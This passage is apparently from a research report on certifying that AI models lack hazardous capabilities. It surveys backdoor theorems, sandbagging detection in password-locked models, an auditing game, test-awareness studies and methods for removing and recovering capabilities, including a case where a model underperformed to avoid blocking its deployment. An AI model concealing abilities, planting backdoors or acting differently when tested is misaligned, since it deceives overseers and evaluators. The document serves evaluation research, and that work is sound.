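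In 2011 Sweden found the parasite in a fox shot the year before. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* reports that a follow-up survey of 2,985 foxes put the prevalence at about 0.1%, with the parasite established in three regions. It may have arrived after 2009, or been there all along at a level too low for the surveys to detect. At 0.1% prevalence, a year's sample of 400 foxes would have missed it about seven times in ten.

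The official criterion was weaker than the word "free" suggests. The EU counted a country as free if it could show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the final hosts, such as foxes, were infected, so a country with a prevalence of 0.1% could still qualify (Wahlström, Enemark and colleagues, 2015, *Present status, actions taken and future considerations*). The same paper reports that Norway's test turned out to be less sensitive than its users had estimated, so earlier calculations based on that estimate were too optimistic. AI laboratories also risk overestimating the sensitivity of their tests unless they measure it on models known to have the capability.

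*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie* explains that absolute proof of freedom from scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, is impossible, and that EU law replaced the idea of a scrapie-free country with one of "negligible risk". Exporters of AI models would do well to claim negligible risk too, rather than the complete absence of a hazardous capability.

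The probability of freedom from disease also has to be recalculated over time, and Sergeant accounts for the chance that the disease has arrived since the last survey. If the grid model had a 9.1% chance of having the capability after its test, and a later update had an independent 5% chance of introducing it, the figure would rise to 13.6%.

### Why prompts are not random draws

The zero-failure bound needs a population to draw tests from. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a fixed collection of 4,961 recorded sessions. In each of 1,000 simulated evaluations, it draws 3,000 sessions at random and calculates an upper limit on the total probability of the kinds of failure not yet seen. Because the whole collection is known, the paper can compare each limit with the true probability. A laboratory testing the grid model has no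 such collection, since nobody can list what the buyer's engineers will ask over the next five years, let alone what a thief would ask.

Test prompts are also often related. Three hundred prompts that reword ten basic requests may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, so dividing 3 by 300 would give a limit that is far too low. Kaur therefore requires not only a large sample but also test inputs that represent those the model receives in use, and success on them must reflect a real property of the model rather than familiarity with the test.

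Even a valid bound on the average would give limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. The laboratory needs 299 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1%. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse the prompt that worked or give it to others.

Suppose someone has trained a model to write attacks only when a prompt contains one particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a laboratory that tried one random string per prompt would need about 626 billion prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. An attacker who knows the string needs only one prompt. Random sampling worked for chips because the seller had to alter them before the laboratory chose its sample, but an attacker can choose a model's input after the laboratory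 has finished testing.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

A backdoor is a hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But the company may have built the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, guarantees approval. It could then sell this service to applicants.

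The paper defines a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from a classifier h that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

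Goldwasser and her co-authors prove this for two levels of access:

| Detector's access | Assumption | Models covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Any | Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| All weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, or grids of points, are hard | Networks with one hidden layer built on random Fourier features, where the first layer's weights are random | No efficient algorithm can tell whether the network has a backdoor |

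They also prove a result like the second one for another simple type of network, under a different assumption. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them, so a state that trusts encrypted communications already assumes that these functions exist.

If the seller may have planted a backdoor of this kind, a laboratory limited to queries cannot rule it out with any feasible number of them. The result for full access is much narrower, because the proof covers only shallow networks with a random first layer, whereas developers train every layer of a large language model. The paper's general-purpose backdoor is also not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights. Access to the weights is therefore still worth demanding, although the theorem does not guarantee that inspecting them will be enough.

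The theorem also implies that, for the models and access it covers, any efficient certifier that never passes a backdoored model must reject nearly all honestly trained ones too. Suppose a certifier passed only classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. It would reject every backdoored classifier, since small changes do fool them. If it also passed a reasonable share of the honestly trained classifiers, it could tell the two groups apart, which the theorem rules out.

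Further training may not remove a hidden capability. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical outputs and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A laboratory would probably become suspicious if training had no effect on a model, but it can't assume that a few rounds of retraining have removed the capability.

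### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem with new co-authors in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). They compare their solution to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers, x and y, within a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three questions looks random, so the chance of any error in a round is at most 45%, and a majority vote over many rounds is almost certainly right. Someone who corrupted the answer to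 one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum.

The paper extends this to machine learning where the true labels have a suitable structure. One method cleans a whole model if the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Others clean the answer to one input at a time if the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. These methods need only query access and assume nothing about the model, so they work even if it was built maliciously. They do make assumptions about the true labels, which the paper shows is unavoidable.

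The paper calls this preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real-world models. It doesn't yet help with the grid model, because nobody knows a simple function that is close to "the correct response to a programming request". The methods are also meant to restore correct answers that an attacker has corrupted, whereas a working attack may be a correct answer to the request that produced it.

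A later result limits what an attacker can hide by tampering with training data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

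This result is reassuring for a seller worried about contaminated data from the internet. It is less useful to a state worried about the seller, because it doesn't cover tampering with the weights or with the random numbers used in training, and the seller controls both. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and having the weights doesn't automatically supply them.

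### What a formal proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input in a defined set. Because the proof doesn't depend on sampling, an adversary can't make the program violate the specification by choosing a particular input from that set.

A classifier can be proved stable under small changes to its input. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a procedure that averages a classifier's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. The averaged output is guaranteed to change very little between any two inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ. A larger σ extends the guarantee to more inputs but makes the answers less accurate, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change the input by much more than σ. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that a malicious trainer could corrupt every answer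 near a chosen input, so that the averaged output there would be stable but wrong.

A seller could also prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. This check would miss the 2022 backdoors for shallow networks, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof would also have to cover those numbers, for instance by having the verifier supply them. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and it would suit a company that rents out computing better than one that uses its expertise to decide how to train the model.

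The harder part of certifying that a model lacks a capability is stating what to prove. "The output changes by less than this amount" is a mathematical statement, but "the model cannot build a working cyberattack" isn't one until somebody defines an attack. Whether a program is an attack depends on the software it targets, including software that doesn't exist yet, and on whether that software's owner agreed to have it tested. Proofs are more practical for the ordinary programs around a model. A seller might prove that the program running the model can never open a network connection, or that a filter rejects every output in a certain format. These proofs can support a claim that a capability is blocked, but not that the model lacks it.

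## Experiments on detecting capabilities a model conceals

To measure the sensitivity of its test, a laboratory has to run it on models that it knows have a hidden ability and count how many it catches, because the grid model's clean result alone is not enough. Researchers call models built for this purpose "model organisms". The trial also needs models that conceal nothing, because a test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but cannot show which ones are hiding an ability.

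A laboratory needs to test its method on many concealing models to show that it rarely misses one. If it catches 29 out of 29, it can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such models. If it catches two out of two, it can claim only 22%. Both figures assume that the test models resemble those a seller might submit, which is much harder to defend than the calculation.

### Passwords and noise

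*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual kind of test model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The researchers could use the password to prove that the ability was there, and then tried to bring it out without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, further training on one good example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor examples worked less well, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this limitation weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for hacking ability in Claude 3 by training it on examples from an earlier Claude.

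Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, wanted a test that needs no examples. They added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and divided the best score they saw by the original score. Noise should make a model worse if it is not concealing an ability, but a concealing model may improve if the noise disrupts the concealment before it damages the ability. The ratio never averaged more than 1.14 for models that were not concealing anything. It ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models they had told or trained to underperform. A simple classifier using this ratio was right 96% of the time on models that were not used to train it.

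In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models that they had made harder to unlock. Fine-tuning (further training) still recovered the abilities, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on the hardened models. However, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method related to steering that did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models and also unlocked programming ability. Because newer methods can overturn earlier conclusions, a certificate should list the techniques the laboratory used and give the date.

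### The auditing game

Most of these early experiments started from a model that everyone knew was concealing something, whereas a certifier doesn't know whether a model is concealing anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025 with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an experiment much closer to a real certification.

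A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were concealing abilities, and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had made the models. Each concealing model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password. The honest models were allowed to lose at most 5 points during preparation, but they could have odd habits that might mislead the blue team. To win, the blue team had to assign every concealing model at least a 90% probability of concealment and every honest one at most 50%, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

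| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of concealment, before it could retrain models | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealing, on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Concealing, only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
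| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It judged one of the five models correctly. The team also said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed, so a real certification would have approved Cedar alone, even though Cedar was hiding its abilities.

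Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar because it made the kind of mistakes that a weaker model makes. The blue team found nothing suspicious in them, but it found plenty that looked suspicious in the honest models' transcripts. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The examiners expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate. A laboratory should be wary of certifying a model, or refusing to certify it, because of how its mistakes look.

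Prompting was no better. The blue team tried many instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising jumps in the score, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did. A jump doesn't show that anyone concealed a capability. It does show that the earlier score was too low, and the certificate has to reflect that.

The most useful evidence in this phase came from probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish honesty from dishonesty using a model's internal signals. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. Later work has not made probes much more reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that they vary from model to model and generalise poorly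 across types of deception. A high reading is a good reason to test further, but a low reading is weak evidence for certifying that a model lacks a hazardous capability.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, then measured the improvement. Cedar improved sharply, by amounts that roughly matched its hidden capability. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, which brought its score to two out of five.

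Oak is the more worrying case for an exporting state, because the seller of the grid model would need to hide only one ability. The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious. It ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points. A laboratory therefore has to train the model on the hazardous task named in the certificate, because training on related tasks can miss a hidden ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests was not enough either, since it improved none of them.

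Entering Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain from retraining overstates its concealed capability. But if the buyer will receive the model's weights, the score after retraining is more relevant, because the buyer can retrain the model too.

Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test after one demonstration, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves. Retraining brought out full performance in both concealing models, but the size of the gain did not reliably show which models had been concealing. This matters less for a certificate, because the laboratory only has to certify whether the model has the ability, and it can judge that from the score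 after retraining without deciding whether the seller lied. An accusation of fraud would need other evidence.

The researchers also tried adding noise after the game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was concealing its ability and 1.04 on tasks where it was not, compared with about 2 for models that had been told to underperform. The signal that Tice and colleagues found seems to depend heavily on how a model came to conceal its ability.

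In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagged none of the others. A laboratory that validates its methods on easy models will overestimate their sensitivity. The two games covered ten models and one group of examiners, which is too few to estimate sensitivity, and the researchers don't offer an estimate.

### When nobody can demonstrate the task

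Training on a correct demonstration requires a person or model that can produce one. The blue team used demonstrations from a stronger model. A laboratory testing the grid model could ask a security expert to write a working attack, but this becomes harder as models become more capable than the experts.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered hidden abilities this way, but in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI-research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Training on example solutions quickly recovered the hidden abilities, and monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also expose them. A laboratory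 that has used only reinforcement learning should report this, because its failure to find a capability is weaker evidence of absence than the same result after training on good example solutions.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tests a situation very close to the grid model's. The paper's altered model reports the software flaws that a weaker supervisor would find anyway but omits harder ones. The original model found about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, and the supervisor found about 8%. The altered model's private reasoning often identified the flaw that its answer left out. Earlier test models revealed what they were concealing after a few rounds of questioning or some training on unrelated text, but this one resisted both much better. The paper argues that success against an easily unlocked model is little evidence that a method will work on a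 more capable one. For the same reason, sensitivity figures from the first password-locked models are probably too optimistic.

Another test, borrowed from neuropsychology, needs neither demonstrations nor access to the weights. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a four-option test should get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 out of 100 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, and found that they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. The test would also miss a model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker model that gets some answers right. So although a score below chance is strong evidence of concealment, a score at or above chance doesn't rule it out.

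### How far effort moves a score

A model can also score badly when nobody is hiding anything, because the laboratory gave it poor tools or stopped too early. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the measured score and the best the model could achieve, can be very large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing model versions did.

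McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores rise as models get more tokens. On a hard general-knowledge exam, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On a software-engineering benchmark that evaluators already ran with a generous limit, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points. Scores on some tests had not levelled off, including a set of 71 capture-the-flag hacking exercises on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models generally gained more from high limits, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

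A certificate should therefore include the budget and show how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still rising when the laboratory stopped, the certificate can show only that the model did not reach the threshold within that budget. When a model fails every task, the laboratory can't tell whether a larger budget was helping, so partial credit helps. One of the study's hacking tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, records how far a model gets even if it never finishes. Three of the five models that took it were still getting further at 100 million tokens.

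### Models that recognise tests

Spending more money and time on testing won't solve the problem if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark described in the paper found scores of up to 95% when the transcripts showed models using tools, as they do in hacking exercises.

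A model's transcripts don't always show that it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones. A laboratory that searches the transcripts for remarks about being tested will therefore undercount how often models detect a test.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. Even so, recognition makes a clean result harder to interpret. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise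 the evaluation. A certifier of hazardous capabilities must also be free to refuse in such cases. Li and colleagues' method works on any model that a laboratory can query, so the laboratory could at least measure how recognisable its own tests are and include the figure in the certificate.

### Researchers, sellers and the models themselves

Sensitivity figures from these experiments depend partly on how the researchers made their test models. In one case in *How to train your model organism* (2026), retraining a test model to make it more capable also raised an auditing tool's accuracy in recovering the model's hidden rule from 56% to 76%. The researchers had expected the opposite. A sensitivity figure measured on one type of model therefore may not hold for another.

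The red team in the auditing game was a reasonable stand-in for a dishonest seller because it deliberately trained its models to fool examiners. But the rules barred it from training them to defeat methods that use the model's internals, and a seller would not be bound by such a rule. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to represent a developer who deliberately hides abilities from auditors, and they point out that such a developer might also make the model resist retraining. A seller could also practise against the published tests. A certifier should therefore treat sensitivity measured on researchers' models as an upper estimate of its chance of catching a seller.

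If a model chose to conceal an ability itself, it is unclear whether these experiments would overstate or understate how easy detection would be. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about whether to do it. A model that had to work out when and how to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning and so be easier to catch. But it might also adapt to the examiners, for instance by performing well during retraining and concealing the ability again afterwards.

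Experiments have produced few examples of models underperforming without being trained or told to. In one, by Tice and colleagues, Mistral Large read a planted note implying that a high mathematics score would prevent its deployment. It then got 20 of 30 school problems right, while two versions of the model with added noise got all 30. Jang and colleagues found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation, but mostly lack the tendency to act on that reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about the models they tested, but a certifier would have to check each new model for the tendency.

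## Experiments on removing capabilities and recovering them

Retraining brings out a concealed capability, but enough retraining will also teach a model a capability it never had. A concealed capability therefore differs from a removed one partly in how much effort it takes to recover. Cedar and Oak, the concealing models in the auditing game, regained their full performance after training on a single correct demonstration. If the seller has really removed the grid model's ability to write attacks, restoring it should take far more data, computing and skill.

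Developers have four main ways to remove a capability. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it does badly on the unwanted subject. Data filtering removes material on that subject before training, so the model never learns it. Suppression during training combines filtering with regular updates that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text while it learns everything else. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of one that has already gone through unlearning. Unlearning needs by far the least compute, because the others require a new training run or something close to it.

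### Recovery cost

A buyer who downloads a model can train it on whatever the seller left out. "Absent" then describes the file on the day of the test and nothing more, so a certificate for an open-weight model should state what it would cost to get the capability back. For a model M and a hazard threshold T, the recovery cost is

R(M, T) = the lowest cost(a) for which performance(M after a) ≥ T

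where a is any course of retraining, together with the data, tools and expertise it needs.

No laboratory can try every attack. If its cheapest successful attack cost $80, the true recovery cost is at most $80, and new research can lower that figure but never raise it. If all its attacks failed, the laboratory knows only that those attacks fail at the budgets it tested, and somebody may later find one that succeeds for less.

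Researchers usually set T at the performance of an otherwise identical model trained without any removal. This makes methods easy to compare, but an exporting state should set T at the fixed threshold in its own rule, because a very capable model could pass that threshold long before regaining everything it had lost.

### Unlearning comes undone quickly

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. The original model answered 70% correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected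 from guessing.

They then attacked each version. The attacks included fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. The strongest attack brought the scores of seven of the eight versions back up to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had already cut its conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, leaving a model that buyers would not have wanted. For six of the unlearning methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points.

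Che and colleagues also propose tampering as a way to evaluate models that customers will reach only through an online service. In 64 of 65 unlearned versions of the model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack tried by the UK AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65. A laboratory could therefore use a short retraining run to estimate cautiously what future prompts might extract. The estimate could still be too low, because there were exceptions and all 65 versions were made by unlearning one subject from one model.

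Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's answers are very weak evidence of how much training it would need to regain a removed capability. They trained one small model on English only and another on English and Korean. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both English and Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained from scratch to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

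So models that give nearly the same answers can differ greatly in how much effort it takes to recover a removed capability, and a laboratory that only sends queries could hardly tell them apart. The formerly bilingual model would also meet the formal definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues defend if the tester measured distance by behaviour.

Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a removal method. They apply ordinary unlearning, damage the resulting model by mixing its parameters θ with random noise N, and then train the damaged model to copy the undamaged one:

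θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here β scales the noise and α sets the extent of the damage, from none at 0 to almost a fresh start at 1. A higher α takes more computing to repair and makes the lost ability harder to relearn. On Korean and on arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the durability of filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The method made biology and cyber knowledge harder to relearn, but general-knowledge scores fell by nearly 5%, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, which a seller with more computing could test.

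### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text on biology that could help in making weapons. The filter had two stages. The first passed any document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents passed. The second stage ran a small classifier on the rest and removed those it labelled hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first stage.

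A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and showed no visible loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

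O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout, which the researchers describe as more than a tenfold improvement on safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on the unwanted subject. An electricity company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own manuals might therefore restore the hazardous capability by accident.

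The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run costs about $50 and conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for under $100. Their estimate assumes that models recover the capability at 305 million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted up to that point. Reversal could therefore cost more, although O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would add very little. They expect obtaining data to be a greater obstacle than the cost of computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

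The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biothreat questions, and filtered models did well on them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried survived fine-tuning combined with the passage. They point out that someone who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. This is a fair reply for questions of fact, but it is less convincing for the grid model, because the hard part is turning a published description of a flaw into a working attack, and the model would do that. A laboratory should therefore give a filtered model documents and a search tool before certifying it.

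Filters can also remove individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical text as a harmless stand-in for a hazard. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 as much training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. It needed about 1/30 as much to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Both figures measure how little the filtered models knew before any attack. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical knowledge took only 13 times as many retraining tokens as restoring an unlearned model's.

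A seller that wants to keep the capability for some customers can instead confine it to a removable module. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with a small separate module for each sensitive subject. What the model learns about virology, for example, is steered into the virology module, which the developer can then leave out. Models with a module left out resisted retraining about as well as models trained on filtered data, at least against a small attack of roughly half a million tokens. A company could use one training run to make both a full version for domestic use and a reduced version for export.

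### Suppression during training

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. It also added a suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps, which made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. A model with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with each larger model. General performance suffered little, though the models became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

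The multiple is large, but the absolute cost is tiny. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, 2.09 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the efficiency and prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this takes less than a minute on one H100 chip and costs the attacker about four cents, compared with a fraction of a cent without suppression. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the attack undid every method they tested, and they don't claim that the trend holds for larger models or real hazards. By the end of the attack, a model with token filtering had also caught up with the suppressed one on medical questions, as opposed to medical papers.

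### Filtered protein models

Maiwald and colleagues studied a real hazard rather than a proxy. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, with a larger effect in larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

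They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Recovery took less than 0.04 × 10¹⁸ operations for the two smallest models, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million parameters, and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, the most expensive case they measured, which cost between $47 and $79. Larger models learned faster from each retraining step, but filtering had left them further behind, which outweighed their faster learning. The recovered models were slightly worse on other proteins, which would hardly deter an attacker. Most of the sequences are public, so data adds little to the price. The researchers tried only one kind of attack, so a cheaper one may exist.

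### Worst-case fine-tuning

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, came closer to what a certifier would do. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible. They assumed a skilled attacker with strong training software and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, and they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. One round of training nearly eliminated refusals without reducing the model's ability. In further rounds, they trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises.

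The retrained model improved a good deal in biology, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. It barely improved in hacking and stayed below o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" threshold in either field.

A certificate could take the same form, with a named threshold, a stated budget and a serious attempt that fell short of the threshold. But in this case OpenAI was testing its own product, with fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues also did not try adding back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, which is the most important attack for testing a claim that a capability has been removed.

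The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, because an attacker has no reason to retrain one model if another available for download is already as good. Making a removed capability harder to recover therefore protects the exporting state only up to the point where it is easier to get that capability from another model.

### Comparing the costs

| Study | Largest model | Hazard or stand-in | Removal method | Recovery cost |
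|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Biothreat-related knowledge | Eight unlearning methods | At most 16 steps and 128 examples, for every method that left the model usable |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | Biothreat and cyber knowledge | Unlearning, then distillation | Higher than for unlearning alone |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat-related knowledge | Document filtering | Resisted 305 million tokens, or about $50 of computing |
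| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Token filtering | 13 times as many tokens as for unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a rare programming language | Removable modules | Similar to filtering, against a small attack |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Filtering plus suppression | 2.09 million tokens, or about 4 cents of computing |
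| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Filtering | $47 to $79 |
| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion | Biology and hacking | Refusal training, with some biology data filtered or reduced | Refusals almost gone; ability below "High" at an assumed seven-figure budget |

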